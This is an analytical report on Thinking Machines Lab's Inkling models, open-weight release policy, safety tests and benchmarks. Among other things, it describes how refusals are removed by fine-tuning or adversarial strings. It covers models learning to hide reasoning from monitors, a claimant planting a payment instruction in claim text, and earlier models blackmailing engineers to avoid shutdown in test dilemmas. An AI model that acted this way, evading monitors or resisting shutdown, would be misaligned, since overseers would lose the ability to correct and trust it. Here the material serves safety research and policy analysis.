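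The results don't carry over from one type of chip to another. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may give a different answer, though it should give that answer consistently. The GPU's basic instructions for multiplying matrices can order their additions differently. An insurer that moved its model to AMD GPUs would need kernels written for them. The lab may face a similar problem when it moves from Blackwell to Vera Rubin.

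Reproducible kernels let researchers repeat a result exactly only if they use the same hardware and software. On other chips, they can only check that the result is roughly the same, which is probably enough for most scientific questions.

### What the lab has published

Thinking Machines Lab's research index, *Connectionism*, lists four posts between 10 September and 27 October 2025. They cover nondeterminism, LoRA, on-policy distillation and Jeremy Bernstein's "modular manifolds", which Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* describes as a way to optimize neural networks. In 2026 the lab wrote more about its own models and its customers' results, such as Bridgewater's.

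The lab's 2025 posts are its best evidence that it has spread knowledge of how to train models. They give enough detail for others to repeat the experiments and find their limits. Later researchers did so, showing that some teacher models make student models worse in on-policy distillation.

The Inkling models have also made the lab's work easier to inspect. Anyone can read the released weights, configuration and code, which is how Raschka could confirm that Inkling rescales each token's vector before the first layer. Thinking Machines Lab kept the weights of Inkling 2 Small closed at launch but has since opened them.

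The lab has said far less about its training data. In Inkling's model card, it gives the model's design, test results and hardware requirements, but says only that the data came from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation. It also warns that the model's knowledge stops at a training cutoff, but doesn't give the date. Willison (2026) found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and the separate document on training data even shorter, with "almost nothing of interest in it". The lab does acknowledge in that document that some of the material may be protected by intellectual property law.

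Without the training data, outsiders can't check whether Inkling was trained on a benchmark's questions, or trace a bias to the documents that caused it. The insurer can't find out whether the model learned about water damage from engineering manuals or from arguments on home-repair forums. Fine-tuning lets the insurer change the model's behavior but doesn't show where that behavior came from.

In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers release the training data and code along with the weights, such as Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. He places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia has released much but not all of their data. Inkling has open weights, but the lab has not disclosed its training data, so the model does not meet Lambert's definition of open source, and the lab is less open about training data than Nvidia,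 its chip supplier.

Few companies publish the data behind their most capable models, and the lab never clearly promised to. Its founding statement mentions sharing "code, datasets, and model specs", but to speed up outside research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Still, the choice of data is a large part of the training knowledge the lab wanted more people to have.

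### Explaining an answer

As of the start of December 2026, the lab doesn't appear to have published any substantial research on how to explain a model's answers. Researchers in this area usually look for patterns in the numbers a model calculates on the way to an answer, then change them to see whether the answer changes too. Open weights let outsiders do this work, but access to a model's 975 billion weights isn't enough to explain its answers.

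Thinking Machines Lab cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a model's refusal of harmful requests could depend on a single direction in its internal calculations, and that removing this direction stopped the refusals. The lab argues that researchers could make discoveries like this only because they had the weights. It also proposes giving vetted safety researchers access to the inner workings of models whose weights are still closed.

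A simpler option for the insurer is to read the reasoning a model writes before its decision. For a disputed claim, this may show that the model misread a date or overlooked a photograph. But a written explanation can sound convincing without being what produced the decision. Training can also affect how much reasoning there is to read. Raschka notes that the lab controlled Inkling's effort partly by penalizing each token during training. Shorter reasoning takes less compute, but it can leave a reader with fewer steps to check.

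Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for research on open-weight models. One suggested topic is why training on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behavior far outside that task. Another is whether models learn to get around monitors that read their written reasoning, and whether anyone can detect it. The announcement cites Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that models can learn to obscure their reasoning when only their final output is scored during training, and that this behavior can spread to new tasks. An insurer that rewards a model only for correct claims decisions would be training it in much the same way.

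## Customers setting a model's values, and the risks of open weights

When a company chooses what to reward in training, it also partly chooses what its model will value. Suppose the home insurer's model can't tell whether a pipe burst or had leaked for months. One insurer may want it to pay, because it considers turning away an honest customer worse than a small loss. Another may want it to send an inspector every time. They could differ on this even if they agreed on every fact about water damage.

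In its July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, Thinking Machines Lab argues that the people and organizations that use a model should choose its values. It calls this "decentralized alignment," in which many owners train their own values into their own models and no single company's values apply to everyone.

### The argument and its objections

The lab claims that values, like practical knowledge, are held by individuals and are hard to gather in one place. A developer that writes one set of values for everybody has to average people's preferences at one moment, which the lab thinks stifles creativity and slows progress. The usual way of training models adds to the sameness. Each developer uses its last flagship model to generate data and score answers for the next, so the new model inherits the old one's character, and every customer gets it.

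People clearly have different values, but a model can affect people other than its owner. When an insurer's model rejects a claim, the customer who made it has values too, but had no part in training the model. Decentralized alignment moves the choice of values from an AI company to the insurer's management, which knows its customers better but saves money by refusing their claims. There are also values that few people would want to vary between owners, such as refusing to help make nerve gas.

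The inheritance that Thinking Machines Lab complains about also affects its own models. Inkling's post-training began with data from other developers' models, including Kimi K2.5, and Inkling-Small learned partly from Inkling as its teacher. The lab also has its own model spec, a set of rules for how its models should behave, and it hired an outside firm to look for violations. Customers who fine-tune Inkling therefore start with a model already shaped by other developers' data and the lab's rules. The 23 models on Tinker come from only seven developers, so customers' models may vary a good deal but still share a few inherited characters.

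The lab also argues that a single place where people set AI's values, even a well-run one, "becomes a locus of power to be captured". A government or a new owner that gained control of one widely used model could change how it treats everybody. The lab connects this to *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 work by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, which argues that governments and companies look after people partly because they depend on people's work. If AI did most valuable work by itself, that incentive would weaken.

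Spreading control among many owners makes it harder to capture everything at once. It does much less to address the economic worry, because an insurer that owns its model can lay off adjusters as easily as one that rents. It also raises the chance that at least one owner chooses badly. If 5,000 owners each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of using a model for serious harm, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 99 percent. Whether spreading control is better than having one shared model depends on how much damage a single owner can do. A badly run claims department can hurt its own customers, while someone with a model that is very good at breaking into computers can hurt many strangers.

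According to the lab, stating a customer's values only in a prompt changes the model's surface properties but not its deeper habits. A developer could make the model more responsive to prompts, but then anyone who can write in the prompt could also change its behavior, a danger for which the lab cites the writer Gwern Branwen. For instance, a claimant might hide an instruction to pay in the text of a claim. The lab therefore argues that owners should put their values in the weights, which only someone with training access can change.

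This is a good reason to prefer training if training changes a model more deeply than a prompt does. The lab's essay cites no experiment on whether it does.

### Whether trained values carry over

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) followed up an earlier study in which models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Working with older Claude models, the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehavior on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although the training had never put the model itself in such a dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

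Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. It improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behavior.

So values can get into the weights and carry over to new situations, but the insurer may not achieve this with the obvious method, which is to train on thousands of past decisions. Its model might learn to give customers the benefit of the doubt about pipes but stay suspicious about stolen bicycles. The Claude experiments suggest that adding the adjusters' reasons to the training data might help, but those experiments dealt with ethical conduct in general, not one firm's preferences.

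A later statement from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is more pessimistic. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also found training that failed to carry over, but the update suggests that their successes were not typical. The lab's complaint that prompts change a model's surface behavior but not its habits seems to apply to a fair amount of training as well.

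Training has done better against faults that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised ways to train ten faults out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, then tried to improve on the result. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits that used long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

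An insurer might be able to afford that kind of repair. But each of the ten faults had public benchmarks, and none exists for this insurer's view of a doubtful claim. The insurer would have to write its own benchmark and include situations unlike those in the training data.

People who work on alignment full time don't consider it solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. Careful testing by the owner is probably enough for a model that sorts insurance claims. It is less clear that thousands of owners without specialists could safely set the values of systems that act alone for days, and the lab has not explained how they would.

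### Removing a model's refusals

Anyone who can train values into a model can also remove them. Developers teach models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons or with attacks on computer systems. The results of this training are stored in the weights, so a person who has the weights can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. The lab concedes the general point by citing the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie too close together to separate.

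Refusals are fairly easy to remove because the behavior is shallow. Thinking Machines Lab cites the finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single internal direction can control refusals, and work by Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Zou and colleagues (2023) showed that a computer search can find strings of text that get past refusals without retraining. The lab concludes that nobody should treat refusal as a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model.

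Release is also permanent, because the lab could delete its files from Hugging Face but not the copies other people have downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists intended uses such as coding assistants and chatbots, but the Apache 2.0 license doesn't restrict users to them.

The lab illustrates the risk with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that this model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. If such a model had open weights, defenders could use it to find and fix flaws before anyone exploited them, but attackers could also use it against the many machines whose owners are slow to install fixes. The lab says it doesn't know which effect would be larger and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe.

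One possible remedy is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, so that removing refusals exposes less. Thinking Machines Lab cites two 2025 studies that filtered pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats, and Chen and colleagues removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lab reports that such filtering lowers scores on tests of harmful capability and leaves unrelated abilities intact. It calls this an open research question, because a model that reasons well enough might infer what the filter removed.

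The idea looks more promising for biology than for computer security. Much dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific protocols and results that a model has to read somewhere. But the lab deliberately trains its models to write and debug software, and those skills overlap heavily with the skills needed to attack it.

### Staged release

The lab set out its policy at the end of July 2026 in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It aims to choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports, then use what it learns to decide whether to go further. The evidence covers both the model and what the lab calls the ecosystem, meaning how well the rest of society can detect attacks, patch systems and limit damage. A model that is too risky to release this year could therefore become safe enough later, even if its weights don't change.

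The policy depends on there being something between ordinary access and a download. Hosted fine-tuning, as on Tinker, fills that place.

| | Ordinary access | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user can do | Send prompts | Also retrain the model with their own data and scoring | Anything, including editing single weights |
| How a user might remove refusals | With prompts that get around them | By retraining | By retraining or editing |
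| Whether the provider can monitor use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether the provider can revoke access | Yes | Yes | No |

The lab says hosted fine-tuning gives users most of the benefits of open weights. It also lets them do more harm than they could with prompts alone, but less than they could with the weights, because the provider can watch for misuse and close an account.

These controls have gaps. On Tinker, the code that scores a customer's answers stays on the customer's computer. The lab can see the tokens and the numbers attached to them, but it may have to infer what the customer is training the model to do. Revoking access is also fully effective only while the base model's weights are closed, and most base models on Tinker have open weights. A customer who has downloaded an adapter can combine it with a public copy of the base model and keep using the customized model after losing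 the account.

Within each stage, the lab would admit some groups before others. Defenders would get ordinary access early, as when Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organizations Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build tools like the one that won an AI security contest run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. The winning team had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Vetted safety researchers could examine the model's internal workings, and the public would get monitored access before any release of weights. The lab doesn't treat these steps as a fixed sequence that has to end in open weights.

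This policy conflicts with decentralized alignment, because a provider that can monitor what customers teach their models, and stop them, concentrates power in itself. The lab can fairly reply that it intends this stage to be temporary. But if models keep getting more capable, the strongest ones may stay in it for a long time, and customers who want the best model would need the lab's permission for the values they give it.

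### How the lab tested Inkling

The lab released the weights of both first-generation models before it published this policy. To decide whether to release them, it asked whether the models would add material risk beyond that of open models people could already download. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

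The lab ran three sets of internal tests. The first covered weapons and offensive hacking, including whether the models could apply their knowledge of these subjects in realistic settings. The second consisted of requests for harmful content, some made while the model was acting as an agent with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. The lab found that the two models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models in all three sets.

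Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before release:

- **Scale AI** looked for violations of the lab's model spec.
- **Handshake AI** tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- **FAR.AI** tried to get dangerous help with weapons and hacking.
- **Apollo Research** looked for signs that the model might escape human control, such as scheming, sabotage, or noticing that it was being tested.

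Thinking Machines Lab reports that, compared with existing open models, the testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk or, where they were testing safeguards, found that the safeguards were not meaningfully weaker. The lab summarizes the work of all four outside organizations in one sentence.

Apollo Research has since argued, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that tests of this type are not enough because outside testers usually see only the finished model shortly before release. By then, a dangerous model may already have caused trouble inside the company, and it may also behave better because it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo wants testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, a role it is seeking for itself. Its argument was about the industry in general, not about Inkling, which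 the lab found to be well below the frontier in the abilities that would matter for loss of control.

The worst-case study was the most relevant test for an open release. The lab fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated the weapons and hacking tests. If refusals had been hiding dangerous skills, these versions should have done much better than existing open models. The lab says they remained comparable to those models and provided no new help, but it published no scores.

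The study measured what the models could do in July with their refusals removed. It doesn't appear to have measured how much more they could do after someone trained them for skill. Cognition, a specialist firm, later trained Inkling-Small and more than tripled its score on a software engineering test. That effort was far beyond an amateur's, but a well-funded attacker might manage something similar for hacking, and no test before release can fully rule that out.

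### Refusal scores

The lab published scores for two public safety tests in the *Inkling Model Card*. FORTRESS uses adversarial prompts to test whether a model gives dangerous help, and harmless ones to test whether it refuses too much. StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | Weights | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
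|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
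| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

StrongREJECT hardly separates the models, since all nine scored between 98.0 and 99.8. FORTRESS is more informative. Inkling had the best adversarial score of the open models, narrowly ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and it answered harmless questions more often. It also did much better than Kimi K2.5, one of the models that supplied its early post-training data, so its training didn't simply reproduce that model's caution.

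Claude Fable 5 resisted the adversarial prompts best, but it scored 55.1 on the harmless ones, which suggests it refused many legitimate questions. This would matter to an insurer, whose fraud investigators might need to ask how people stage a burst pipe.

These scores describe Inkling as released, and a user who retrains the model can undo them. The lab also found that Inkling sometimes goes along with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play. It advises developers to check the model's inputs and outputs with separate filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard. These filters protect a business from its own users, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

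### A baseline that moves

Other developers use the same standard for release. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), from Meta's safety teams, concludes that a 32-billion-weight coding model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present, and gives this as the reason for releasing the model's weights.

The standard makes sense for one model at a time, because withholding Inkling would do little to stop an attacker who can download something equally useful. Over a series of releases, though, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved all at once. A model slightly more dangerous than the existing ones doesn't add "material" risk, so its developer releases it, and it becomes part of the baseline for the next.

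It also makes one lab's decisions depend on what other labs do, and for Thinking Machines those are mainly Chinese labs. The testing firm Artificial Analysis calculated in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that Inkling 2 Small would become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once the lab released the weights. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was still slightly ahead on the same index, at 32.6 to 30.6, according to *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저*. The index measures general ability, not danger, but it shows how close the lab is to being unable to say that a stronger model is already available.

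### The policy in use

The lab had already held weights back once, when it previewed Inkling-Small on 15 July but, as Axios reported, kept the weights until it had finished testing. It released them 15 days later. Inkling 2 Small was the first model subject to the written policy. Thinking Machines Lab introduced it on 5 November with closed weights, available only through Tinker, and released the weights about a week later. The lab had also tried out early versions on the coding tool OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha.

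The one-week wait looks more like a short delay for testing than the gradual gathering of evidence that the policy describes. A week is long enough to finish some tests, but not for defenders to build much or for patterns of misuse to emerge among customers who have only just started training. The lab also announced the timing of the release before the outside tests were complete, so it evidently expected the model to pass. A longer wait might have achieved little for a model close to those already in circulation, though, and the lab had argued in July that stages need to move quickly.

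Neither the lab nor an outside tester appears to have published the results of those tests. The release implies that the lab was satisfied with them.

The lab published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, its laptop-sized model, on 20 November, the day it announced the model, with no closed stage first. According to TrustList, the model card includes the lab's own safety tests.

The lab did study one risk raised by this model's design. Because Inkling 2 Mini repeats its middle layers for every token, it can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor it by reading its written reasoning could miss more. The concern also applies to other designs. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

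To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab used a research model that can run its layers different numbers of times. The length of task it could handle without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. Its written reasoning got shorter but stayed legible, and its results on sabotage tests showed no upward trend. The lab released this research model too, so others can check the result. Outsiders can also look for hidden reasoning in the model's internal calculations, which they couldn't do with a closed model.

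The July policy left the hardest decisions open: how much evidence the lab needs before it widens access, what to do when that evidence is uncertain, which new abilities should halt a release, and how to measure whether society is ready. The lab promised a more detailed framework with criteria for access and conditions for stopping. In November it still cited the July essay as its approach, and it appears not to have published the framework by the start of December. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the lab followed a rule or decided case by case when it set a week's wait for Inkling 2 Small and none for Inkling 2 Mini.

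## How capable the lab's own models are

The lab could release its weights so soon partly because its models were well behind the strongest ones available. This gap made the releases safer but left the lab some way from its founding aim of building more "generally capable" AI.

A generally capable model does well on many kinds of task. Its weakest results matter as much as its average, because a high average can hide a skill the model lacks. A frontier model is generally capable and also close to the best model available when it is released. There is no agreed cutoff for how close, but a model that scores half as high as the leader on demanding tests is clearly not at the frontier.

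Customers who plan to retrain a model care more about how good it becomes after training on their own data than how good it is at release. Ordinary benchmarks test only the released version, so a model could score far below the best models and still be a good base for retraining.

### Inkling in July 2026

At the launch, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that Inkling was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". The table compares it with the best-scoring open and closed models in the lab's own comparisons.

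| Test | Inkling | Best open-weight rival | Best closed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.1% | 99.2% (GLM 5.2) | 99.9% (Claude Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 77.6% | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 63.8% | 82.7% (GLM 5.2) | 89.5% (GPT 5.6 Sol) |
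| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 57.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 77.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8% | 81.4% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 73.5% | 79.0% (Kimi K2.6) | 84.2% (Claude Fable 5) |
| VoiceBench (spoken questions) | 91.4% | 89.4% (Nemotron 3 Nano Omni) | 94.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Inkling failed 22.4 percent of the SWE-bench problems, more than four times as many as Claude Fable 5. It was much closer to the best open-weight models on that test, but it was well behind GLM 5.2 on expert questions and command-line work. AIME has become too easy to show much difference between the models.

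GDPval-AA, a test of realistic work tasks, uses Elo ratings like those in chess. Inkling's rating was 1238, GLM 5.2's was 1514 and Claude Fable 5's was 1760. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of *d* points wins a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

so graders would prefer Claude Fable 5's work to Inkling's about 95 percent of the time.

The lab took some of these scores, including those for Humanity's Last Exam, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But it ran Inkling's coding tests itself, and for most rivals it used the scores their developers had reported. The software around the model affects its scores. The lab reported 63.8 percent for Inkling on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) lists 55 percent.

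The firm also combines several tests into a single score, its Intelligence Index. Inkling scored 41, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). That was three points above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous American leader among open-weight models, but ten below GLM 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put GPT 5.6 Sol, which was already out when the lab released Inkling, at 61 in early September, so Inkling was about 20 points behind the frontier by this measure.

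The model did best at following instructions, where it beat every closed model in the comparison, and at understanding speech, which many open-weight models can't take as input. It also used fewer output tokens than GLM 5.2, averaging 25,000 per task on the index compared with 43,000.

Forecasting was another strength. The lab trained Inkling on real questions whose answers had since become known, using a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. One such rule is a penalty of (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is the forecast and the outcome is 1 or 0. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, the expected penalty is

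0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*²,

which is lowest when the model says 70 percent. On ForecastBench without web search, Inkling scored 61.1, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and just behind Grok 4.3 at 61.7. The lab ran this test on a slightly different version from the one it released.

Factual knowledge was a clear weakness. AA-Omniscience subtracts the share of questions a model gets wrong from the share it gets right, and counts "I don't know" as zero. If *a* is the share it gets right and *h*, the "hallucination rate", is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining, then

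score = *a* − *h*(1 − *a*).

Inkling got 40 percent right and had a hallucination rate of 63 percent, for a score of about 2. Claude Fable 5 scored 40.

The lab had tried to train this habit out of Inkling with rewards that favored answering only when the model was likely to be right. For example, if a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 0, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50 percent confident. The training doesn't seem to have carried over very well to this test, where Inkling's hallucination rate was 63 percent.

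### How Inkling-Small caught up with Inkling

Two weeks later the lab released Inkling-Small, which scored 40 on the same index with 28 percent as many weights as Inkling. It scored slightly higher than Inkling on Humanity's Last Exam (32 percent to 30) and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming (49 to 46). The two models tied on Terminal-Bench.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the smaller model's results to revised training data and methods, distillation from Inkling, and two extra weeks of reinforcement learning on coding. Before those two weeks, an early version scored 77.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and the released model scored above 80. The lab didn't publish separate results for each change, so it's hard to say which mattered most. The gain from distillation also depended on training Inkling, the larger model, first.

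Inkling-Small did much worse than Inkling on tests of factual knowledge. It got 31 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions right, nine points fewer than Inkling, and its overall score was −9 because it gave more wrong answers than right ones. On SimpleQA Verified, the early version scored 20.9 percent, less than half of Inkling's 43.9. Artificial Analysis notes that lower accuracy is typical of models with fewer weights. A model can use the same reasoning method on many problems, but it has to store each obscure fact separately. That would explain why better training made up for Inkling-Small's smaller size in reasoning but not in factual recall.

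The home insurer supplies the relevant policy wording with each claim, so it might worry more about Inkling-Small's other weakness, its score on τ³-Banking, which tests agents on banking tasks. Inkling-Small scored 15 percent, and Inkling scored 24 percent.

### The second generation on a harder index

Inkling's score on the Artificial Analysis index later fell from 41 to 12 after the firm replaced many of the tests, although the model's weights hadn't changed. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had nearly mastered and added long office-work projects. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Sixty percent of the index uses private test sets or held-out answers, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

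Scores from July therefore can't be compared with scores from November. The gap between two models can also change with the version. It was 3 points between the best open-weight and closed models on version 4.3, and 12 points on version 5. All scores below are from version 5 or its minor update, at high effort settings.

| Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 60 |
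| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Promised, but not yet out in October | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Open since mid-November | 31 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Open | 20 |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 13 |
| Inkling | Open | 12 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of all of these in mid-November. The median for large open-weight models was 23, nearly twice the score of Thinking Machines Lab's original Inkling. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* lists the smaller model at 13 on its highest setting and 10 on the next highest.

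The rise from 13 to 31 in just over three months is large, but Inkling 2 Small still scores only half as high as GPT-6.2 Astra. It is close to the best models whose weights were available in October, but it isn't a frontier model by any reasonable cutoff.

Its individual results are very uneven. The last column below gives the best score Artificial Analysis had recorded for any model by late October.

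| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (tasks in business software) | 46% | 78% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code a maintainer would accept) | 25% | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| HLE-Diamond (a revised Humanity's Last Exam) | 29% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 13% | 67% (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 6% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |

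The model scores more than half as high as the leader on business software and accepted code, but it fails nearly all the scientific research tasks. In its founding statement, the lab named scientific discovery as one of the main reasons to build highly capable models.

It is much less likely than Inkling-Small to answer a factual question wrongly. In tests by Artificial Analysis, it attempted 53 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions, compared with 77 percent for Inkling-Small. It answered 34 percent of all the questions correctly, up only slightly from 32 percent, but about 64 percent of the answers it gave were correct, up from 42 percent. An insurer would generally prefer a model that declines to answer over one that gives a wrong answer.

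Inkling 2 Small writes about 150,000 tokens per task on the index, four times as many as Inkling-Small, and costs $1.18 per task instead of $0.20. Some of the improvement may come from thinking for longer. Effort can greatly affect scores on these tests. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum. Inkling 2 Small is still far cheaper than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has a similar score and costs $7.77 per task. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 in October at $1.27 per task, so customers could buy a much more capable closed model for almost the same price.

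### Coding against rival open models

Thinking Machines Lab published these coding scores, in percent, for Inkling 2 Small and other open-weight models. A dash means the lab gave no score.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4 | 28.5 | 14.2 | 17.3 | 7.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 63.4 | 68.5 | 60.0 |
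| SWE-bench Pro 2 (Hard) | 86.3 | – | – | 88.2 | 82.4 |
| Vibe Code Bench 1.1 | 81.6 | 87.7 | 30.8 | 85.0 | 76.2 |
| PostTrainBench 1.2 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 36.8 | 31.5 | – |

Inkling 2 Small is in the leading group but doesn't come first on any of the five tests. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats it on three of the four tests with results for both. The model card is slightly less favorable than the announcement. *Thinking Machines Lab, 활성 17B의 2세대 모델 Inkling 2 Small을 Tinker에 먼저* points out that the card adds 17 rows of results, including a score of 82.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, below those of both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

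The lab also tested models on 69 difficult GPU-kernel tasks, with four attempts and ten hours for each. Inkling 2 Small solved 54.25 on average, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 60 for Claude Opus 5.5. The running total of solved tasks, averaged over the ten hours, was about 49 for Inkling 2 Small and about 50 for Claude Opus 5.5, so Opus must have gained most of its lead late in that period. This is one of the lab's better results against closed models, in a skill its own engineers need.

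Inkling 2 Small takes only text and images, while Inkling and Inkling-Small also take audio, so an insurer that wanted to train a model on recorded phone calls would have to use the first generation. Inkling 2 Small also divides text into tokens differently. In a test by the Korean forum's writer, it used about 31 percent more tokens than Inkling-Small for the same Korean text, which raises the cost of using it in Korean.

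Inkling 2 Mini, the laptop-sized model, did well for its size. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that it matched Qwen3.8 27B with a fifth as many active weights and finished tasks about four times as fast. It scored 20 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 12 for the original Inkling, with less than 3 percent as many weights. Thinking Machines Lab reports that it scored 48.2 percent on DeepSWE, the highest among open-weight models with under 100 billion weights. Small closed models can still be better value. GPT-6 Luna scored 28 on the index at $0.15 per task, while Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.59 per task.

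### Data from Kimi K2.5 and "trained from scratch"

Thinking Machines Lab introduced Inkling as "a model we trained from scratch", but disclosed that the model's post-training began with data from other developers' models, including Kimi K2.5. Axios reported that this data was used in the "final training phase", but reinforcement learning came afterward.

Both statements can be true. In this field, training from scratch normally means starting with random weights instead of another model's. Inkling meets that definition because the lab did all the pre-training itself. Inkling would not meet it if the lab had started with Kimi K2.5's weights and trained them further, as Cognition did with Kimi K3.

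The lab relied partly on other developers' work. A newly pre-trained model rarely works through a problem in an orderly way or uses tools properly, so developers usually train it on good examples before reinforcement learning begins. A company with an earlier model can use it to write these examples. The lab had no such model, and paying people to write long solutions is slow and expensive. Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (2026) cites the use of Kimi's data and an expert design taken from DeepSeek-V3 as a big reason for the lab's speed. The lab began collecting data for its models only in 2025, according to Thinking Machines' *Training Data Documentation*.

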